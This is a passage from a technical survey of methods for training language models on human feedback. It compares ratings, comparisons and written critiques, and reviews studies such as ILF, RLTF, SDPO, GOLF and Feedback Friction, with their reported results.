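The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons are the most precise form of feedback. Metz and colleagues expected them to be, but *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), cites earlier research in which annotators agreed with each other no more on comparisons than on ratings.

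More detailed feedback can be more reliable. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a factual question, some relevant passages and a model's answer, and had them mark three kinds of error. Two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and 85% on whether the answer left something out. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. For example, 75% of the answers left something out, and two people who each marked a random 75% of answers as incomplete would agree 63% of the time.

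Wu and colleagues report that the same workers agreed less when comparing answers than when marking errors, and they attribute this to the more concrete definitions in the marking task. Whether a passage supports a sentence is a more definite question than which of two answers is better. The workers still rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The researchers had also chosen these 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test. Reliability therefore seems to depend on how definite the question is and who answers it, and expressive feedback need not be less reliable than comparisons.

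### What a critique costs

The common claim that a critique takes three times as long as a comparison comes from an appendix to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. The researchers timed annotators as they judged or wrote summaries of Reddit posts.

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Compare two summaries | 61.5 seconds |
| Write a critique of one summary | 182.5 seconds |
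| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds |

The annotators were experienced, paid workers from a data-labelling company, and the researchers had carefully selected and instructed them. The texts were short, with summaries of about 30 tokens and critiques of about 20. The averages exclude tasks that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes. The lower limit probably removed mostly quick comparisons and the upper limit mostly slow critiques, so the true ratio may be larger than three. Chaudhari and colleagues repeat the figure in their survey but rightly call it task-dependent.

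Wu and colleagues found a different ratio. Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer and write a corrected version. In the same time, they could compare all six possible pairs of four answers, although marking errors is not the same as writing a free critique.

Feedback can also save time compared with demonstrations. Writing a critique of a Reddit summary was only 7% faster than writing a better summary. For the longer factual answers, marking up an existing answer took less than half of the roughly 15 minutes that other researchers had reported for writing one from scratch. Critiques presumably save more time as the work gets longer, at least while finding faults remains easier than doing the work.

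These times let us estimate the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback, which Casper and colleagues consider fundamental. The earlier critique of the egg answer carried about 5 bits, roughly thirty times as much as a typical comparison. If it takes three times as long, it still supplies about ten times as much information per minute. That advantage disappears if the training method ignores most of the text. In the summarization data, 77% of critiques concerned missing content, 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. A program that recorded only this category would get about 1 bit from each critique. Three comparisons by the same annotators, who agreed with each other 70% of the time, would supply about 0.9 bits if their mistakes were independent. The critique category and the comparisons convey different information, but the calculation suggests that a critique's efficiency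 depends at least as much on how the learner uses it as on how long it takes to write.

The annotators reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming, but an annotator who overlooks a fault when writing a critique will probably overlook it again when asked whether the critique is complete.

### Telling a robot to keep away from the stove

Feedback in words can be faster to give than comparisons. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people taught a real robot arm how they wanted it to move, for example when picking up a spoon. They had to watch two movements to give a comparison, but only one to say how it could be improved, as in "move farther from the stove". Learning from words took 11.3% less time by the paper's measure of efficiency, probably because making a short remark takes less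 time than watching a second movement. People also scored the results 23.9% higher on average, and most preferred this method.

The method uses each remark as evidence about a reward. One network represents a movement as a list of numbers $\phi$, and another represents the remark as a list $\psi_l$ of the same length. The researchers train both networks beforehand on pairs of movements, each with a description of how the two differ, such as "move higher". The sum $\phi + \psi_l$ then represents an imaginary movement that follows the remark's advice. The reward model learns to score this movement above the original, as in an ordinary comparison.

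It also learns from what the person didn't say. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed instead, so keeping away from the stove probably matters more to them. For each of several other remarks $l'$ that the person might have made, the reward model assumes

$$P(l \text{ over } l') = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi_l) - r(\phi + \psi_{l'})\big).$$

Jeon and colleagues worry about guessing the other remarks a person might have made. Yang and colleagues address this by drawing those remarks from a list they collected in advance. Each remark concerns only one aspect of the movement. This language is much simpler than what people say when they criticize an essay, where the list of things they might have said has no obvious end.

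### Letting the model ask

Someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve. A person writing instructions may not notice that this is unclear, but a model that is unsure can ask. In Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, GPT-4 interviewed people about their preferences and then predicted their decisions. The aim is to find a way of asking that minimizes

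$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s))\big],$$

where $s$ is everything the person has said, $C(s)$ is the time and effort it took them, and $A$ measures how far the model's predictions $\hat f(s)$ differ from the person's real decisions $f$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort is worth spending for better predictions. In the experiments, everybody had five minutes, so a better method was one that led to better predictions in the same time.

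The 388 participants each dealt with one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. People disagree about all three, so GPT-4 couldn't get the right answers from pretraining alone. It asked some participants open-ended questions, such as which hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others answered yes-or-no questions or judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article about fusion cuisine. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without being asked any questions. For the article topic, two further groups labelled real articles, which a program picked either at random or for variety.

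Afterwards, participants judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had said and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked how quickly this score rose over the five minutes. The interviews often produced more informative responses than the written paragraphs or the labelled examples. Participants also said that an interview took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

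That last result addresses a weakness of unprompted critiques, because an interviewer can raise a revealing case, like the displaced coin in CoinRun, even if the person giving feedback would never have thought of it. However, each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 participants. GPT-4 also had the interview in its prompt and used its existing understanding to extend the answers to new cases, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from being trained on the interviews.

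In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to choose which questions to ask readers about their news preferences. GPT-4 first listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. The statistical model tracked which weights on these features were still plausible for a given reader, and chose each question to maximize the mutual information between the weights and the reader's answer. This favors questions whose answers would differ across the plausible weights. If almost all of these weights favor science over celebrity news, a question about the two subjects has a predictable answer and reveals little. GPT-4 turned the chosen question into ordinary language and made up articles to illustrate the options.

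About 40 people tried each version and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. The statistical model's questions worked better than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. The statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions were far more useful than comparisons of either kind, apparently because GPT-4 made good use of what people said but poor use of which option they picked.

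Each approach makes up for a weakness in the other. The statistical model is good at inferring preferences from people's choices, but only preferences about the ten features on its list. An open-ended interview lets people mention anything, but the conclusions depend on how the language model interprets what they say.

### Turning reasons into dimensions

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) combines choices with language differently, using language to limit which explanations of a choice a model considers and then letting people correct the one it selects.

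In one example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student likes small classes, not that the student prefers names that come earlier in the alphabet, although both explanations fit the choice equally well. A standard preference model lacks this common sense. It represents each option by an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and is fitted by finding weights on those numbers that explain the choices. Twenty choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights. Language models, however, tend to give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice in words, and the method transfers some of this common sense to the preference model.

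First, the open model Qwen3-32B reads 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and writes five reasons why somebody might choose each option. It groups these reasons, about a thousand in total, into themes and condenses the themes into a short list of named dimensions. Films and moral dilemmas each have ten dimensions. Those for films include emotional depth, action intensity and humour, while those for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, privacy and efficiency.

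The language model then compares many pairs of films on each named dimension separately. For humour, it judges which film in each pair is funnier, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a humour score for every film. A regression then finds the direction $v_k$ in the 4,096-dimensional embedding space that best predicts the score. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two options in choice $t$, then $v_k^\top \delta_t$ estimates how much they differ in humour.

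The preference model's only inputs are these ten differences, the list $u_t$, and it learns ten weights $\theta$ for each person. It can't learn that someone chooses by alphabetical order unless alphabetical order is one of the ten dimensions. This gives developers direct control over inductive bias, because before learning begins they rule out most of the generalizations that would fit the choices.

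The list of reasons why people might choose something comes entirely from the language model, so it may omit reasons that matter to participants. For example, none of the ten film dimensions concerns actors, even though the film descriptions given to the embedding model include the cast.

### Editing what the model inferred

Participants can still influence the weights directly. After each choice, the screen shows what the model would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, in sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version, people keep or remove each statement. In the other, they can move it along a five-step scale, which for films runs from preferring to skip something to loving it. Averaging these responses gives a second estimate of the person's weights, $\bar\theta$, based on what they said. The final weights minimize

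$$-\sum_t \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^\top \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said.

An edit can help in the earlier example of accuracy and confidence. Any two weights that add up to 2 fitted the labels, and the learner settled on (1, 1) instead of the true (2, 0). Suppose the labeller keeps the statement "You value accuracy" and removes "You value confidence". The method scales the edited response to the same size as the learner's weights, which gives $\bar\theta$ = (1.41, 0). If $\lambda$ is negligible, the learner now picks the weights closest to $\bar\theta$ that add up to 2, which are about (1.71, 0.29).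 For the new pair, where the more accurate answer sounded less confident, the predicted gap changes from −0.5 to about 1.3, so the learner now favours the right answer with the same labels as before.

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered two studies, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the other 19. For the group that only made choices, they compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the same space. For the two groups that also edited the model's statements, they compared the named dimensions with and without the edits.

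The size of the improvement depends on $\lambda$, $\mu$ and how the method turns people's responses into numbers. The table gives results for the settings used during the study and for settings the researchers tuned afterwards on some participants and tested on others.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
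| Named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Keeping or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Moving statements on a five-step scale | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Named dimensions clearly predicted people's choices better than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline because they discard most of what distinguishes the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which principal component analysis finds without using language. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these directions on dilemmas and about as well on films. The names also let people read and correct the result. Neither the random directions nor the principal components used the full embedding, which a standard reward model would use.

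The edits had a smaller effect. With tuned settings, they improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and with live settings, only one of the four improvements was statistically significant. They helped most when the model had seen few choices, which makes sense because few choices leave the most undetermined. On films, the more expressive five-step scale did better than keeping or removing statements, but on dilemmas it did not, and the difference there could easily be chance.

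The researchers also simulated participants whose edits reflected their true preferences except for occasional slips. On dilemmas with live settings, the five-step scale improved accuracy by 5.7 points for simulated participants and by 1.1 for real ones. The gain may have been smaller for real people because their stated preferences match their choices less closely than in the simulation.

### Summaries that people preferred

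At the end of the session, participants in the editing groups saw two summaries of their own preferences, one based on their choices alone and one that included their edits. They rated which they preferred on a six-point scale, scored so that zero meant no preference and positive numbers favoured the edited summary. The averages were 0.47 and 0.64 for dilemmas, and 1.07 and 1.37 for films. People liked the edited summaries more for films, although the edits had improved accuracy there by only 0.1 and 0.5 points at the settings that produced those summaries, and neither improvement was distinguishable from zero.

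A person who has just removed the statement that they love action films will naturally prefer a summary that leaves it out. This could be because the summary is right, or only because it repeats what they said a few minutes earlier. Participants also rated one prediction from each model, usually on a pair where the two models disagreed, and they rated the edited model's prediction as more accurate. This is some evidence that the edits captured something real, but participants judged only one prediction per model and already knew what they had told the edited model.

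It might also be that the edits describe people's considered preferences better than 20 quick choices do. Someone may sincerely want to watch more serious films and still pick the comedy, so lower accuracy on the choices wouldn't prove the edits wrong. Still, user satisfaction can't replace a test on new choices. A company that let people correct a written profile of their tastes and asked only whether they liked the result could wrongly conclude that the corrections had improved its predictions.

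Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test the method on chatbot answers with participants, but they did generate 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These captured 6% of the variation between answers, whereas the ten film dimensions captured 15% of the variation between films. The 15 dimensions also overlapped with each other more than the film dimensions did. One of them is sustainability, which annotators in the Community Alignment dataset seemed to dislike when it was irrelevant to the question. An annotator using this method could have removed the statement that they dislike sustainability, but couldn't have said that the eco-friendly hotels were irrelevant, because none of the 15 dimensions covers relevance to the question. None covers accuracy either.

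## Training a model on written critiques

A labeller can make any point in a free-form critique, including that the eco-friendly hotels were irrelevant. But training requires a computable objective, such as imitating a text or maximizing a score. The methods for training a language model on critiques differ mainly in how they turn a critique into such an objective.

### From a draft to a training example

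Scheurer, Korbak and Perez proposed Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), an algorithm that turns a written critique into a text for the model to imitate. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version with worked examples, one of which starts from a Reddit post about an invitation to spend Mother's Day with a boyfriend's parents.

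InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, drafted a summary in which the poster felt weird about the invitation, didn't want to imply that she would one day become the parents' daughter, and wondered whether it was too soon. In the critique, one of the researchers called this mostly correct but asked for it to mention that the relationship was just starting and the couple hadn't talked about a future together. The researcher also wanted it to include that the poster couldn't spend the day with her own mother, which was one of the boyfriend's reasons for inviting her.

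InstructGPT then wrote 20 refinements based on the post, the draft and the critique. A program selected the one whose embedding was most similar to the critique's. In this refinement, the poster feels weird because the couple haven't talked about a future together, and she can't spend the day with her own mother. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the selected refinement from the post alone.

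The selected refinement covers most of the critique but omits the poster's question about whether the visit was too soon. Another refinement included advice to accept the invitation, though the critique's writer hadn't asked for this. When asked to improve the draft without a critique, InstructGPT returned it unchanged.

### The Bayesian reading

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* shows that ILF, like preference training, can be understood as Bayesian inference. Let $c$ be the post, $x_0$ the draft, $f$ the critique and $x_1$ the refinement, and let $\mathcal{I}=1$ mean that a summary is good by human standards. Training should raise the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes a good summary. For any distribution $q$ over summaries,

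$$\log p(\mathcal{I}=1\mid c) \;\ge\; \sum_{x_1} q(x_1\mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)\;p(\mathcal{I}=1\mid c,x_1)}{q(x_1\mid c)}.$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)\,p(\mathcal{I}=1\mid c,x_1)$. This is Bayes' rule, with the policy as the prior and the judgement of quality as the evidence. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so ILF approximates it with

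$$q(x_1\mid c)\;\propto\;\sum_{x_0,f}\pi(x_0\mid c)\;p(f\mid c,x_0)\;\pi(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)\;e^{R(c,x_0,f,x_1)/\beta}.$$

The score $R$ is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the refinement incorporates the critique. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring refinement, which gives the selection step. With $q$ fixed, raising the bound means minimizing $-\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)]$, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

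Only one of the four factors in $q$, the probability of the critique, describes what a person does. A language model writes the draft, interprets the critique and judges the result. An alternative derivation weights each refinement in proportion to its quality divided by its probability under $q$. Nobody can calculate that probability, so the researchers assume it is constant. If the model tends to add unrequested advice to its refinements, the method does not correct for this, and the policy will learn to do the same.

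### What the critiques added to summaries

ILF needs a model that can follow a critique, and in the GPT-3 generation only the largest could. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* tested this on sentences containing up to ten insults, where the model had to remove up to three of them and change nothing else. The 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.2% of the time.

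The researchers wrote all 100 critiques used in the 2022 experiment. One of them compared the trained model's summaries of 100 new posts with those written by Reddit users, and preferred the model's 51% of the time. The same comparison gave 44% for a model trained on unrevised drafts and 35% for InstructGPT, each with a standard error of about 5 points.

The 2023 experiment was larger, with 5,000 critiques from paid annotators and 698 test posts, and it compared the models' summaries with better human ones. With only 100 critiques, ILF did no better than training on unrevised drafts, and worse than InstructGPT. With all 5,000, evaluators preferred its summaries to the human ones 31.3% of the time. That rate was 28.9% for training on 5,000 human summaries, 27.3% for training on 5,000 unrevised drafts, and 22.5% for InstructGPT.

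The same annotators also made 5,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model. InstructGPT wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked one. A separate evaluation gave these results:

| Method | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on critiques followed by refinements | 26.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements (ILF) | 36.0% |
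| Best of 64 summaries from InstructGPT | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 summaries from the ILF model | 50.8% |

Comparisons took a third of the time to collect and gave better results than one round of ILF. The two methods weren't tested on quite equal terms, because picking from 64 summaries takes much more computation for every post, and ILF had to start from plain GPT-3 because OpenAI's service didn't allow fine-tuning of InstructGPT. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best, so each probably contributed something the other didn't.

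The critiques account for only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's refinements to its drafts 59.4% of the time even when it had seen no critique. This rose to 63.9% when it had seen a critique, and to 69.1% when one refinement was also selected from five. The selected refinements dealt with the critique's most important point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for refinements written without the critique. The study did not train a model on refinements written without critiques, so it is unknown how much the critiques contributed to the final policy.

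By 2023 the researchers had switched from embeddings to the yes-or-no question for selecting refinements, because embeddings did no better than chance with many different annotators. The refinement chosen with the question beat a random one 56% of the time. The longest refinement beat a random one 65% of the time, so evaluators may have been rewarding length again.

In principle, repeating the algorithm with new critiques of the improved model's summaries should improve the model further. In small trials with 100 critiques per round, two and three rounds did no better (49.4% and 50.9%) than training once on the same number of refinements from the first round. Retraining GPT-3 from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds did better, at 55.6%. The researchers suspect that continued training made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

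### Seventy-eight programs

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to short Python exercises, where unit tests can check the result. Annotators explained what was wrong with failed programs and how to fix them. The researchers used 44 of these critiques, along with the annotators' corrected programs, to train a copy of the 6-billion-parameter model CodeGen to make repairs. Given critiques for another 128 exercises, the copy produced working programs for 78 of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on those 78 programs and tested it on 100 other exercises.

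| Training data | Chance that one attempt passes |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs based on InstructGPT's critiques | 25% |
| Programs corrected by people | 33% |
| Repairs based on people's critiques (ILF) | 36% |

ILF scored 10 points higher than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues highlight a larger rise, from 22% to 36%, but the 22% comes from training on the dataset's solutions, which had made the model slightly worse. They suggest that some of those solutions were too unlike the model's own code to be easy to learn from. Training on programs corrected by people worked almost as well as ILF, so much of the benefit may come from training on repaired versions of the model's own mistakes, whoever repairs them.

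The content of the critiques mattered for the repairs. Before any training, CodeGen repaired 13.8% of the failed programs within ten attempts when it saw the right critique, and 4.0% when it saw a critique of a different program. But the copy's success rate fell as critiques addressed more bugs. The method also discarded all 50 exercises whose critiques it couldn't use, and the model may well have had the most to learn from those.

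In 2023 Scheurer, Korbak and Perez wrote that they had not demonstrated better sample efficiency (more improvement from the same amount of human feedback). They were discussing a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the 5,000 comparisons had worked better than the 5,000 critiques. Chen and colleagues conclude that ILF is more sample-efficient than training only on demonstrations, which are finished answers, and ILF did score higher with equal numbers of training examples. The two statements are compatible because they compare ILF with different methods.

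Even that advantage is clearer for code than for summaries. The lead over human summaries was 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other. The number of examples also understates the work involved, because the 78 training programs required 172 critiques and 44 corrected programs.

### Learning from the second attempt

ILF trains the model to imitate only successful revisions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), which also lets the model learn from failed revisions. The model answers a prompt $x_0$, receives a critique, and writes a second answer $y_1$ from a longer prompt $x_1$ that includes the critique. RLTF aims to improve the first answer, since users rarely supply critiques in advance.

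The self-distillation variant trains the model to give the second answer straight away. It changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\Big[\big(R(x_0,y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts at that prompt. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts succeed. A correct revision then counts +0.75, and a wrong one −0.25. If $b$ were the average of the second attempts, as is usual, the model would learn nothing whenever every revision succeeded, which is when the critiques have helped most. Setting $b$ to zero makes the method equivalent to imitating only the correct revisions, and this did worse in the experiments.

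The feedback-prediction variant trains the model to write the critique that its answer will receive. It adds the following loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, with $c_h$ as the critique of answer $y_h$ to prompt $x_h$:

$$\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \log \pi(c_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Big].$$

Training a model on written critiques puts the critic's words into the training target. Song and colleagues argue that this helps because a model that almost never succeeds gets very little information from rewards, while every failed answer still comes with a critique. A related idea worked less well in the 2023 summarization study, where GPT-3 was trained to write a critique and then a refinement. This method scored 26.1%, the worst result of any method in the study.

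Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, rather than people, wrote all the critiques in RLTF, for a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The main baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, without a critique, except for WritingBench, which is scored from 1 to 10.

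| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

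The middle column shows results for a model trained only to use feedback within a conversation. The model makes an attempt, sees a critique, and tries again, and it is rewarded for both attempts. Song and colleagues found that this training improved second attempts, but on most tasks the first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO. The binary matrix puzzle was a clear exception. Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve text without changing the model's weights, did well at story writing but barely improved on the untrained model in the puzzles.

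The most informative control replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The algorithm and tasks were the same, so the difference must come from the content of the critiques. But the critic was a model about thirty times as large as the learner, and some of the benefit may have come from knowledge that the larger model passed on. We can't tell from this experiment how much an ordinary person's critiques would have helped.

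A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own answers when it has no outside feedback. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, up to five rounds of self-critique improved the answers, and adding the critique-prediction loss increased the improvement. Most of the benefit came in the first few rounds.

### Hindsight on every token

Writing a second answer isn't strictly necessary. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, keep the original answer and use the same signal as Kleine Buening and colleagues, the change that feedback makes to each token's probability. The method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), minimizes

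$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big).$$

The left side is the model's prediction for the next token given the question $x$ and the answer so far. The right side is the same model's prediction when the feedback $f$ is also in its input. The stop-gradient operator makes training move the left side towards the right, not the reverse.

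In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model was given this feedback, its probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range. SDPO therefore corrects that part of the answer and barely changes the rest, whereas GRPO would give every token the same penalty.

The feedback in the main experiments came from programs. For competitive programming problems, it consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the model had already found one in another attempt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27.9% on 131 LiveCodeBench problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. The final scoring used the training problems with extra hidden tests, so these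 figures don't measure success on new problems.

SDPO gives the model both richer feedback and a separate signal for each token. To tell the two apart, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the signal into one number per answer, as GRPO does. This still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method. They also varied what the model saw as feedback:

| Feedback | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
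| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

So error messages were most useful in combination with a correct solution.

The baselines also include ILF's recipe, which fine-tunes the model on successful answers it wrote after seeing the feedback. This reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers as SDPO. But SDPO depends heavily on how well the model interprets feedback. It beat GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

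SDPO trains a model to answer as it would after reading the feedback, but such answers don't always earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a broad class of these self-distillation objectives cannot guarantee improvement. It proposes DistIL, which still uses the model with feedback as the teacher and trains on the student's own answers. DistIL replaces the divergence with a forward cross-entropy, which averages over the teacher's predictions instead of the student's. It did better than both SDPO and GRPO on science, coding and mathematics.

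### Pooling the critiques of failed attempts

Reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt at a prompt fails, because no attempt beats the average. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called GOLF. It puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt, and the model uses them to write a new set of refinements. If almost all the original attempts failed, one successful refinement replaces a failed attempt. For example, if eight attempts all score 0, the model learns nothing from them. Replacing one with a refinement that scores 1 raises the average to 1/8, so the model is trained toward the refinement, which is 7/8 above the average, and away from the failures, which are each 1/8 below it.

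GOLF uses GRPO's loss but adjusts it for the inserted refinement. The model wrote the refinement with the critiques in view, and many of its tokens would be unlikely without them. GOLF therefore replaces the ratio $u$, a token's probability without the critiques divided by its original probability with them, with $u/(u+0.1)$. A token that is ten times less likely without the critiques then has a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.1. This keeps unfamiliar but useful steps from having too little influence.

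GOLF also trains the model to write refinements from feedback in the same run. Huang and colleagues had noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at improving its own answers at inference time. Training the model to answer and refine together should also yield better refinements to insert.

Qwen3-235B again wrote the critiques and gave the rewards, this time on 7,500 prompts from real ChatGPT users, and GPT-4o judged the results. GOLF's reported 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency is relative to GRPO with the same source of rewards but no critiques. On one test, GOLF matched that baseline's final score after 80 training steps, 2.25 times faster. But GOLF also generates refinements, in groups the same size as its groups of first attempts. Most of the advantage might disappear if efficiency were measured in generated answers instead of training steps.

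The final scores are better evidence. GOLF averaged 50.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 39.9 for the baseline, which uses no critiques, and 69.3 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.0. With Llama, almost half of GOLF's lead over the next-best method comes from one measure, a length-adjusted win rate. Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques but doesn't pool them across attempts, scored 40.9 and 67.0, hardly better than the baseline. On these open-ended tasks, a critique of one answer seems to have helped little unless the model could also compare that answer with other failed attempts.

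### Critiques that models don't take up

All these methods assume that a critique changes what the model does next. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions, without any training. A model answered questions from nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever the model was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without giving the answer away, using the correct answer and the full solution if there was one. The model had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier answers and their critiques.

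Detailed critiques helped a great deal. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options, although they could have succeeded by eliminating wrong answers.

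OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. It attributed 63–100% of them to resistance, meaning that Claude failed to incorporate clear, accurate feedback. The percentage depended on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classifications 96% of the time. The highest percentages come from small sets, such as AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. "Resistance" may also be too strong a word, because the model may have tried to apply the correction but lacked the skill.

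Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why some errors persist. None of the factors they examined (the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic and the number of reasoning steps) predicted which errors would persist, and different models kept failing on different questions. Forcing a model to avoid its earlier answers helped but didn't eliminate the errors.

Jiang and colleagues suggest training models to be more receptive to feedback, and some of the 2026 methods do this. Song and colleagues' two-attempt training improved answers after a critique, and GOLF trains models directly on refinement. These results suggest that friction depends at least partly on training, although neither study repeated the ten-attempt test. The models that Jiang and colleagues used are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

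The effect of friction depends on the training method and on whether a program can check the result. With SDPO, the model learns nothing from a critique that doesn't change its probabilities. ILF uses tests to detect failed repairs, but it then discards the critique. When no program can check the result, a refinement that doesn't incorporate the critique can end up in the training data, as happened with many of the Reddit summaries.

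### What happens to the reason

Most of these studies test a model on the kind of task it trained on, with answers that a program or a judge can score. The critiques help the model find better answers, but the reward or the selection step already defines "better". Nobody needed the critiques to choose between two rules that both fit the training data, so the higher scores don't show that people can choose what a model generalizes.

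The methods also keep different amounts of the critic's reasoning. The remark about the egg answer was "don't say 'definitely', since it depends on the size of the egg." ILF would train the model on the question and an answer without "definitely". That example fits a rule about eggs, about cooking or about expressing certainty in general. SDPO would make "Definitely" less likely at the start of this answer, and the network's inductive bias would determine how far the change spread. Only feedback prediction would also train the model to produce the reason, and even then the model might learn to write the criticism without following it.

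Some results bear on generalization. Training on story writing with RLTF improved scores on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing, though Song and colleagues saw the largest gains where training and test tasks were most alike. Training on programming feedback with SDPO lowered the model's score on a creative writing test from 13.7 to 11.1. Training with GRPO, which used no written feedback, lowered it to 10.8.

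## Putting critiques and reasons into the reward

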